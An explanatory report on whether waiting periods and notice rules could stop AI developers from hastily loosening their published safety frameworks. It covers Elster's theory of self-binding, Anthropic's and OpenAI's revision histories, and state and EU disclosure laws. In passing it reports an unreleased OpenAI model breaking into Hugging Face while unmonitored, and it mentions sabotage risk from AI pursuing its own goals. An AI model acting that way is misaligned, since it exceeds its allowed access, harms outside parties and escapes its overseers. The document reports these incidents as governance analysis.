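# Delay, Double-Passage and Cooling-Off Rules for Loosening AI Safety Commitments

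## What is a delay rule, and how could one protect a safety commitment?

A delay rule requires a waiting period between the decision to make a change and the change taking effect. Many constitutions require lawmakers to wait, or to vote twice, before they amend the text, and many US states make gun buyers wait up to two weeks to receive the weapon. The companies that build advanced AI publish safety commitments that they can rewrite themselves. A compulsory wait might protect those commitments from hasty or self-serving changes, but it might also do nothing if a company that wants a change just waits until the period ends.

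### Safety frameworks and their weak point

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a company first piloted one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): the three above, plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

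Much of a typical framework consists of conditional promises. OpenAI, for instance, sets a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. A loosening is a change that lets a developer do something its framework forbade, or skip something it required. For example, OpenAI would loosen its framework if it raised that threshold or accepted weaker safeguards for models that reach it.

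When METR compared the twelve documents, it found an update clause in every one, but only nine of the companies had set conditions for halting deployment and only eight for halting development. Companies have good reason to include an update clause, since they are still learning which tests are informative and should replace bad ones. But the same clause also permits a rewrite meant to clear the way for a model the company wants to sell. A promise to stop at a certain threshold does not constrain the company until a model reaches it, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to move the threshold. Lenders once had a similar problem with absolute monarchs, and they gave worse terms to a king they knew could cancel his debts at will.

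California's Senate Bill 53 closes part of the gap by requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. But the duty to comply applies only to the current text, so a developer can avoid a breach by rewriting the framework first, as long as the new version still covers the subjects the statute lists.

### The forms of delay

A notice period is the time between publishing a change and putting it into effect. For example, a landlord might write in March that the rent will go up in May. The landlord has already decided and the tenant has no vote, but can use the time to argue, budget or look for another flat.

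A cooling-off period is a required wait between making a decision and acting on it. A familiar example is the waiting period for buying a gun. The wait is meant to give the buyer time to reconsider, so nobody else needs to know about the purchase. Consumer law often serves the same purpose by letting the sale go through at once and giving the buyer some days to cancel.

Double passage requires the same text to be approved twice, usually with an election in between. A tennis club might do this on a small scale by having two successive annual meetings vote on a change to its rules, with both needing to approve it. A standstill is a duty not to carry out a transaction while an authority reviews it. For example, homeowners who have applied for permission to build an extension may not start digging until the council has answered.

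Richard Albert, in *Temporal Limitations in Constitutional Amendment* (2016), distinguishes a deliberation floor, the minimum time that must pass before a vote, from a deliberation ceiling, the maximum that may pass. Italy has a floor of three months between two parliamentary debates. Australia has both, since a referendum must take place two to six months after Parliament votes. A ceiling prevents people from acting on an outdated approval. Albert also describes "safe harbours", periods in which nobody may propose an amendment. In Estonia, after an amendment is rejected, nobody may propose another on the same issue for a year. A developer under such a rule could not withdraw an unpopular proposal to loosen a commitment and bring it back the next month.

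A delay rule differs from forbidding a change or requiring a larger majority for it. Ekeli, in *How Difficult Should it be to Amend Constitutional Laws?*, lists delays alongside supermajorities, referendums, ratification by the states of a federation, and the absolute entrenchment of some clauses. A supermajority rule gives a veto to a minority, and absolute entrenchment gives one to the people who wrote the clause. A pure delay lets the same people make the same change by the same margin, only later. Ekeli's own proposal requires a delay but no supermajority. A simple majority in each of two successive parliaments is enough if the votes are at least a year apart, though a referendum must follow. For individual decisions, Grossmann (2025), in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, reports an experiment on whether people treat a waiting period and a hard cap on risk-taking as substitutes.

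One argument for the weaker tool is Ekeli's warning that very rigid amendment procedures push courts and politicians towards change outside the formal rules. Similarly, a developer that could not amend its framework might reinterpret a threshold, or decide that a new model falls just short of one, and outsiders would find that harder to see than an announced revision.

### Elster's argument

The theory behind delay as self-protection owes most to the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster. Its standard example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) argues that people limit their own options to guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, which means making a plan and then abandoning it when the time comes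 to act. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, avoid learning about it, or make it available only after a delay.

Delay guards against decisions made in passion because emotions tend not to last. Elster notes in *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007) that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, more Americans expressed an interest in joining the army, but enlistment did not rise. The time between wanting to join and signing up was long enough for the emotion to fade.

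Delay works differently against temptation. Elster imagines a bottle of wine that will give its owner 5 units of pleasure if he opens it next year and 9 if he opens it the year after. The owner discounts the future steeply, dividing any pleasure by one plus the number of years until it arrives. Today, opening the bottle next year is worth 5/2, or 2.5, to him and opening it the year after is worth 9/3, or 3, so he plans to wait. A year later, he compares 5 now with 9/2, or 4.5, and opens the bottle. Suppose instead that the merchant who stores the wine releases it only a year after a request. The owner then always chooses a year ahead, when the later date is worth more to him. A developer with a finished model and an unfinished safeguard faces a roughly similar choice.

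The closest example in Elster's work to a rule on loosening a commitment comes from a cocaine addiction centre in Denver. Doctors who were patients there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing their drug use and asking it to revoke their licence. The centre would post the letter if they tested positive. A patient could withdraw by submitting a notarised declaration, but had to wait two weeks to get the letter back. Patients who changed their minds about withdrawing during that time had to start a new two-week wait if they wanted to try again. (A restart, which begins a delay again when a proposal is altered, works on a similar principle.) Many patients started the withdrawal procedure, but none let the two weeks run out. This is an encouraging case for delay because patients were always free to withdraw, but they had volunteered because they wanted to stay clean, and Elster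 gives no numbers or comparison group.

The centre also held the letter, and Elster insists that whoever enforces a promise must be independent of the person who made it, because otherwise that person can revoke it. Samuel Taylor Coleridge hired a man to keep him out of druggists' shops, but when the man did so, Coleridge pleaded an unforeseen emergency and threatened to sue him for assault. Spinoza, in a passage Elster quotes in the second chapter of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), praised the crew for ignoring Ulysses's later orders and thought a king's ministers should likewise disobey commands that break fundamental law. If a company's management can shorten the company's own notice period, it can escape its commitment as Coleridge tried to escape his.

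Elster later came to doubt that the argument carries over from persons to states. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he credits a remark by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip that political actors try to bind other people, never themselves. Elster thought this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, divides Elster's doubts into two. The first is that constitutions may bind only other people. The second is that they may not bind at all, because a society has almost nothing outside itself to enforce them.

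A company is better placed than a society on the second count, because legislatures, courts and regulators stand outside it and can hold it to a timetable. On the first count it looks more like a state, since the executives who wrote a framework may have left by the time others want to loosen it, and a delay written into statute would be an outside constraint from the start. That need not be an objection. Rothwell argues that Elster was wrong to assume that a real commitment must be one people impose on themselves, and who imposed the delay matters little to anyone worried about a dangerous model.

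A harder problem is knowing which decision deserves protection. Pelc (2026), in an essay that shares the title of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A developer that later wants to loosen a rule may know more than it did when it wrote the rule, and may be right. A delay suits this uncertainty better than a prohibition because it still lets a sound change go through.

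### The case that a determined developer just waits

Sceptics can start from Elster's own early definition of self-binding. As Rothwell sets it out, people have not bound themselves if the old option is still available when the time comes to act. A notice period leaves that option available. It can stop people who are drunk, furious or frightened, because they will feel differently next week. But a company that loosens its framework because a competitor is ahead and a model is ready is acting on an interest, which will still be there when the notice period ends. Elster partly concedes this when he writes that a second legislative chamber gives impulses time to cool so that reason "(or interest!)" can take over again.

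The company can also plan for the wait. If the wait is sixty days, it can publish the loosening sixty days before the launch that needs it, without delaying the launch. Delay might even make the loosening easier to approve. Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, discusses Daniel Herz-Roiphe and David Singh Grewal's recommendation to delay when hard reforms take effect, because lawmakers who would refuse a reform today may accept one that starts later. Similarly, company directors who would balk at weaker safeguards for this month's model may find it easier to agree to them for next year's.

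This objection is strong if only the decider's state of mind can change during the wait. But other things can change too, and a delay could work in four ways.

### What has to happen during the wait

Outsiders may use the delay to read a proposed change and respond. *Read the Bill Rule for Congress* compares two American versions of this idea. One would give members of Congress time to read a bill before they vote, while they can still reject it. The other was Barack Obama's campaign pledge to leave non-emergency bills open to public comment for five days before signing them, which let the public object but not block a bill. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) defends timing rules partly as a remedy for agency problems, in which people acting for others serve themselves instead. For this to work on a safety framework, the developer has to publish the actual text,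 preferably with a redline, a copy marking every difference from the old version. Somebody competent has to read it before the period ends, and the developer has to care about the response, because staff might leave, customers might object or legislators might act. Public feeling also cools with time. Elster recalls that many Belgians wanted collaborators tried quickly after the Second World War because they had seen the will to punish fade after the First.

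A delay gives the deciders' impulse, or the pressure on them, time to pass. Blackman (2013), in *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*, thinks legislatures need a waiting period as much as gun buyers do, and proposes that no bill come to a vote until some months after its introduction. Emergency laws could pass at once but would lapse within days unless a supermajority renewed them. Such a rule works only if the impulse or pressure is temporary, the wait outlasts it, and the deciders can't easily cut the wait short. It might help when a board panics after a rival's launch, but not in a race that goes on for years, where the pressure could be worse at the end of the wait than at the start.

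If the wait is longer, the deciders may be replaced before the second vote. Albert calls this the intervening elections model. Denmark, Norway and Sweden use it, with one parliament proposing an amendment and the next, elected in between, having to consent. For the model to work, an election must fall within the wait, and the people who choose the new deciders must be independent of the old ones. Voters also need to know that the change is at stake, or they will choose on other grounds and the second vote will be a formality. AI developers hold no public elections, and a board that picks its own successors is a poor substitute for one.

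Finally, a delay may give someone with the power to block a change time to use it. A standstill depends on this, and the blocker needs legal authority, enough information to judge the proposal and enough staff to finish before the delay ends. Even then, the power may go unused. Norwegian law lets people commit themselves in advance to three weeks in a psychiatric institution, with no right to change their minds, but the doctors are free to release them early. Elster thinks the scheme fails for that reason, and that patients would need the right to sue a hospital that released them too soon. A regulator that may stop a loosening but has no duty to examine it could fail in the same way. If the regulator does examine the change and refuses it, though, the developer gains nothing by having waited.

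## How much warning have AI developers given before loosening their commitments?

AI developers have usually given no warning. Anthropic revised its safety framework seven times between October 2024 and May 2026, and each time it announced the new version on the day it took effect. OpenAI published its 2025 revision one day before releasing the first model it had judged under the new rules. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework, but it apparently did not publish a draft, so outsiders could not tell whether the new rules would be looser.

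### Anthropic's notice clause

In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, Anthropic promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to list the differences in a changelog. The promise set no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could have published a new version and applied it an hour later. But it did have to publish first, and an employee who saw the company acting on an unpublished rule could have reported a breach.

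Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still contained the same sentence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with a promise to share a new version "prior to or on its effective date". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, keeps those words. This wording allows Anthropic to apply a new rule hours before publishing it, as long as both happen on the same day.

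Anthropic did not draw attention to the change. Its two-sentence changelog entry for version 3.0 describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post for details. In that post, Anthropic (2026) explained the main changes at length but did not mention notice.

The new wording may only describe what the company was already doing. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its framework, and every entry from version 2.0 to version 3.3 has the same date as the version it announces. The log gives dates but not times, so it doesn't show whether the earlier versions were published before they took effect. The old promise to publish changes before they took effect still applied to version 3.0. Both dates for that version are 24 February, so the public had a few hours at most to read it beforehand.

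Anthropic can change the notice clause through the same procedure as any other part of the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. If Anthropic adopted a longer notice period, the board could remove it in the same way.

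Outsiders also need a way to find what has changed. Anthropic's log includes redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite might be too cluttered to help much, but without one, readers could find the new notice wording only by comparing two long documents clause by clause.

### Which revisions were loosenings?

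Many of Anthropic's revisions loosened some rules and tightened others. The table sorts the main changes, based on the company's changelog and the versions themselves.

| Version and effective date | Looser | Tighter or clearer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Routine tests at least every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin in the tests; an early autonomy threshold no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
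| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | None |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | No general promise to pause; publication allowed on the effective date | Risk reports every three to six months; outside review in some cases |
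| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | None clear | AI research threshold defined more precisely |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | None | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for new biological weapons requires a more capable model | Same threshold covers somewhat smaller catastrophes |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Fewer staff see unredacted risk reports; reports may leave out the last 30 days | Company must disclose when it redacts a public report |

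Some of the loosenings in version 2.0 followed lapses. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the required margin between a model's abilities and a dangerous capability. The new version doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the three-month schedule had made teams test often instead of well, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate a precise margin. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company that has just missed a target is badly placed to judge alone whether the target was wrong.

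A company's summary of a revision can also make it look stricter than it was. In its web log, Anthropic called the changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) minor and described three additions. The web log left out a dropped promise that is recorded in the changelog inside the policy document. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so that it would know how to recognise a danger point before reaching it. It dropped the promise because, it said, dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

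Other changes are hard to classify as loosening or tightening, even with both texts side by side. In version 3.0, the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the current definition, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The new capability requirement allows more capable models to stay below the threshold, while the lower damage requirement brings more weapons within its scope. Anthropic said the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

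Anthropic has changed its definition of automated AI research twice since version 3.0. At first, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in overall AI capabilities, not the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic said on its website that the clarification did not significantly change the substance, though its changelog acknowledged "some substantive changes". Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI dramatically speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue instead of accelerating.

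That may be a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also postpones some of the company's duties. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such a model. If a delay rule applied only to loosenings, someone would have to decide whether a change like this one was a loosening. If the company decided, it could call the change a clarification and skip the wait.

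Version 3.4 also affected who inside the company could object. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. It said the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely. But staff who see the full report are among the few people who can tell whether the public version omits anything important.

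### Changes just before a launch

A loosening deserves more suspicion when it would affect a model already in training or testing. Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Opus 4 was the first model it released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter of the two sets of safeguards it had defined in detail. ASL-3 includes protections against the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

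Version 2.2 narrowed that part. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to defend against. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, so an employee with no unusual skill could qualify.

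Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) than through theft. It thought employees added little to the risk because few of them would be capable of stealing a model. For automated AI research, it was more worried about an AI system sabotaging the company's work than about anyone stealing the weights.

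The argument may be right, but it does not depend on anything Anthropic would have learned in the last week before launch. The company could have made it months earlier, when nobody would have suspected it of weakening a standard it was about to have to meet. Under a sixty-day notice period, the change would have taken effect on 13 July, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard or hold Opus 4 back for 52 days. To release the model on 22 May under the narrower standard, it would have had to publish the change by 23 March. A developer that planned ahead would still have launched on schedule, but it would have had to defend the change in public for two months beforehand.

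OpenAI left a smaller gap. It published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released o3, the first model launched under that version, the next day. Among other changes, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories the framework tracks and said it would address it through other means, such as its product usage rules. OpenAI must have finished most of its assessment of o3 before the public could read the new rules, so any objection to them would have come too late to affect the launch.

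The dates alone are not strong evidence of bad faith. Developers release models so often that many revisions will fall close to a launch by chance, and a launch is also a natural time to discover that a rule is unclear. Version 2.2 looks worse than most because it relaxed a requirement that was about to apply to a model for the first time.

### Anthropic drops its general promise to pause

Version 3.0 was a much larger loosening. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once, the company had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the earlier policy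 as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not implement adequate mitigations before reaching the next level. Pausing was the default, though a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones.

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new biological weapons, for example, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to send policy recommendations to governments. It says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.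 It still promises to delay a highly capable model, but only in certain situations that depend on its competitors' actions.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not confidently claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. Longer studies did not resolve this, because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for example, describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the later levels loosely, but that this would have undermined the purpose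 of the policy.

A collective action problem lay behind these, and GovAI identifies it as the main justification. If one careful developer pauses while others go on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence over how the technology develops. This is a serious argument against an unconditional pause, but a much weaker one for changing the rule immediately. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. If so, it had time to publish the text, listen to objections and put it into effect two months later.

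One possible reply is that a threshold was already close, but the old rule would probably have taken Anthropic little extra time to follow, at least at that threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. If the next model had crossed that threshold during a notice period, the old policy would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. But Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

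Anthropic says that after it released version 3.0, readers pointed out two passages that needed clarifying, and it amended both in version 3.1, 37 days later. One amendment clarified the definition of automated AI research. In the other, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which was already true and did not restore a duty to pause. Both amendments were modest, but they show that outsiders will read a framework closely enough to improve it within a few weeks. With a notice period, they could have done so before the policy applied.

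### OpenAI's rewrite in 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to two events. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also found signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The company called this evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day.

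With Astra nearly ready, OpenAI had a strong reason to move the threshold, but it first paused training for about two weeks and made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token (a word or part of a word) that a model processes and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI required this monitoring even though it adds about 20% to the computing needed.

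OpenAI also judged Astra by the old rules. On 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model to receive that rating, which requires stronger safeguards. No new version of the framework seems to have appeared by early December 2026. If so, OpenAI has given more than three months' warning that its rules will change, far more than Anthropic gave for any revision from 2.0 to 3.3. But until there is a text, nobody can tell which commitments are at risk, and OpenAI could still publish the final version on the day it takes effect.

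A notice period for revisions also wouldn't cover changes in how a company carries out its existing framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whichever account is right, a company can disband the group that assesses its most dangerous models without changing its framework.

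## What do AI laws say about when a changed framework must be disclosed?

California, New York and Illinois give a developer 30 days after changing its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification. These laws therefore let a developer loosen its framework, release a model under the looser version and tell the public afterwards. Under the EU's code of practice, the regulator gets the new text within five business days, though the public may get only a summary. The code may be stricter than the state laws, because one clause arguably requires a developer to finalize its framework two weeks before a launch.

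### The four sets of rules

The California Legislature acted first, with *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. Under this law, "large frontier developers" that make a "material modification" to their frameworks must publish the modified framework and a justification "within 30 days". They must also review their frameworks at least once a year. The law covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

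New York's lawmakers copied that sentence almost word for word into the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The amended text from the New York State Senate takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the Springfield Business Journal. The Illinois General Assembly's text requires developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027 but does not require a framework until 2028. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* traces the later date to amendments that drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI and Anthropic.

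Companies can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The independent experts who led the Code's drafting, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, assumed that this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

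| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework rules start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | Final text July 2025; voluntary |
| Who must comply | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
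| Which changes count | "Material" ones, with no definition | Same | Same | Any update |
| Deadline | 30 days after the change | Same | Same | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Who receives the new text | The public, on the company's website | Same | Same | The EU's AI Office, unredacted; the public gets a summary "as necessary" |
| Required explanation | A justification, with no set contents | Same | Same | A changelog giving how and why, a version number and a date |
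| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | None under the Code; AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. California's maximum equals 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, so a developer in a hurry might treat it as a cost of launching. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York originally set its maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million. Lawmakers later cut them to bring the law closer to California's.

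### When the 30 days begin

Under the state laws, the disclosure period begins when a developer "makes" a modification, but a company might approve a change on one date and apply it on another. Suppose its board votes on 1 March for a change that takes effect on 1 June. If the period begins with the vote, the company must publish by 31 March, and the public gets two months' warning. If it begins when the change takes effect, the company can wait until 1 July to publish. Most revisions so far have taken effect on the day they were published, which suggests that few developers would give advance notice voluntarily.

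Outsiders also can't tell when the disclosure period begins. Board meetings are private, and none of the three states requires the company to publish the date of the change. A developer that missed the deadline by two months could claim that it had made the decision last week. The EU changelog, by contrast, must include the date.

The developer also makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. California's SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, and the definitions in the New York and Illinois laws don't cover it either. In May 2025, Anthropic described its narrower security standard as a minor revision to a footnote. If SB 53 had been in force, the company could have argued that it did not have to justify the change. It would still have had to put the new text on its website eventually, because the law requires developers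 to publish the framework they apply, but the 30-day deadline covers only material changes. The EU avoids disputes over materiality by requiring a changelog for every update.

A developer with a vaguely written framework can also avoid the deadline by relaxing its practice without changing the text. An early version of California's bill required a safety protocol written "in specific detail", according to the amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the final law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each of ten subjects. New York's wording is stricter, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle them. All three states also let a company redact its framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but a reader could still miss a loosening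 inside a redacted passage.

The state laws treat tightening and loosening a framework alike. There is a good argument for letting a tightening take effect before it is published, because a developer that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its rules immediately and write the explanation later. That argument doesn't apply to loosening them.

Publishing a changed framework only after the change has been made makes objections much less useful. Critics have to call for a reversal instead of opposing a proposal, and by then customers may have built products on the new model. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them.

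The same laws set stricter deadlines for other disclosures. A developer must publish a transparency report on a new model before or when it releases the model. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 30 days to disclose a change to their framework. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing models. The final text dropped that condition, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

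### A loosening followed by a launch

Suppose a developer's framework forbids it to release a model with dangerous hacking skills until outside experts have spent four weeks attacking the model's safeguards. On Wednesday 1 March 2028, when all three state laws apply, the board deletes that requirement with immediate effect. The developer releases such a model on Monday 6 March, day 5. On Friday 31 March, day 30, it publishes the new framework and its justification for the change. The developer has signed the EU code and sells the model in Europe.

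In California, the company must publish a transparency report by 6 March that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to meet its framework. A careful reader might notice that nobody had spent four weeks attacking the safeguards, as the framework still on the website requires, and start asking questions. The company could not claim to have met the old requirement, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. A report that left readers believing the old rule still applied might also be misleading. But if the company words the report carefully, it can publish the changed framework on 31 March and still be on time. By then the public will have had access to the model for 25 days without knowing that the developer had loosened the rule for releasing it. California could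 penalise a false or misleading statement, or publication of the framework on 1 April, but probably not the launch itself.

An employee who objected during those 25 days would have limited protection. California protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not when they tell a journalist. The report must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. An unpublished loosening is not a violation until day 31, so before then the employee would have to show reasonable cause to believe it created such a danger.

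The result would be the same under the current text of New York's law. But the state's new AI office may make further rules on reporting and publication, and the RAISE Act specifically mentions having developers send the office their frameworks. The office could try to use this power to require earlier notice, although a developer might object that the legislature has already chosen 30 days. For now, a large developer must file a new disclosure statement if the names of its contacts change materially, but not if it rewrites its safety framework.

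Illinois adds an annual independent audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its framework. In this example, the auditor would probably find that it had. The audit would be more useful if the company had lied about the timing, because board minutes might show that the directors did not delete the requirement until 8 March, in which case the launch on 6 March broke the framework then in force. But the public might have to wait a long time to find out, because audits are annual and the company has 30 days after receiving a report to publish it.

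In Europe, the company would miss an 8 March deadline to give the AI Office the full new text, including a changelog explaining the deletion. Even if it had done so that day, the AI Office would have learned of the loosening two days after the launch, although the company would already have had to prepare a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

The launch may also have come too early under the EU code. Signatories must have "confirmed" their framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If this applies to the version that governs the new model, a company that confirmed its framework on 1 March could not launch the model before 15 March. But the clause appears in the measure on creating a framework, not the one on updating it, so the company could argue that it met the requirement when it confirmed its original framework years earlier. Even on the stricter reading,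 the two weeks would mainly help the AI Office, since the company need not publish anything during that time.

The EU code also limits what a company may change. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If a company deleted an outside testing requirement that other leading developers had, the AI Office could challenge the deletion, whatever its timing. A signatory that expects to fall short of its framework must also plan how it will comply. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic replaced some targets it had missed with looser ones, which the three state laws do not prohibit.

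### The duty to follow a framework that the company can rewrite

All three states can penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". That duty covers only the current text, so a company that wants to break a commitment has a reason to amend the framework first, since amending it afterwards would not undo the breach.

The 30-day gap leaves it unclear which version binds the company before it publishes the new one. The state laws require a developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a single framework. An attorney general could argue that the company must therefore follow the published version until the new one replaces it. On that reading, the company in the example broke the law on 6 March. The company would answer that the legislature allowed 30 days to publish a modification it had already made, which makes little sense if the modification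 has no force until publication. A court might have to choose between the company's reading, which fits the wording better, and the attorney general's, which fits the purpose of a public commitment.

The duty to comply with a published framework could also make a voluntary delay enforceable. All three laws require the framework to describe how the company will revisit and update it. Suppose a company wrote there that no loosening, including any change to this clause, would take effect until 60 days after publication. If it then loosened a rule overnight, it would violate its own framework, and the attorney general could sue. To remove the clause, the company would have to publish the proposal and wait 60 days. The penalty would still be small, and no state requires such a clause.

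The laws also set no minimum level of safety for a revised framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A developer must describe its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it can raise them as high as it likes if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

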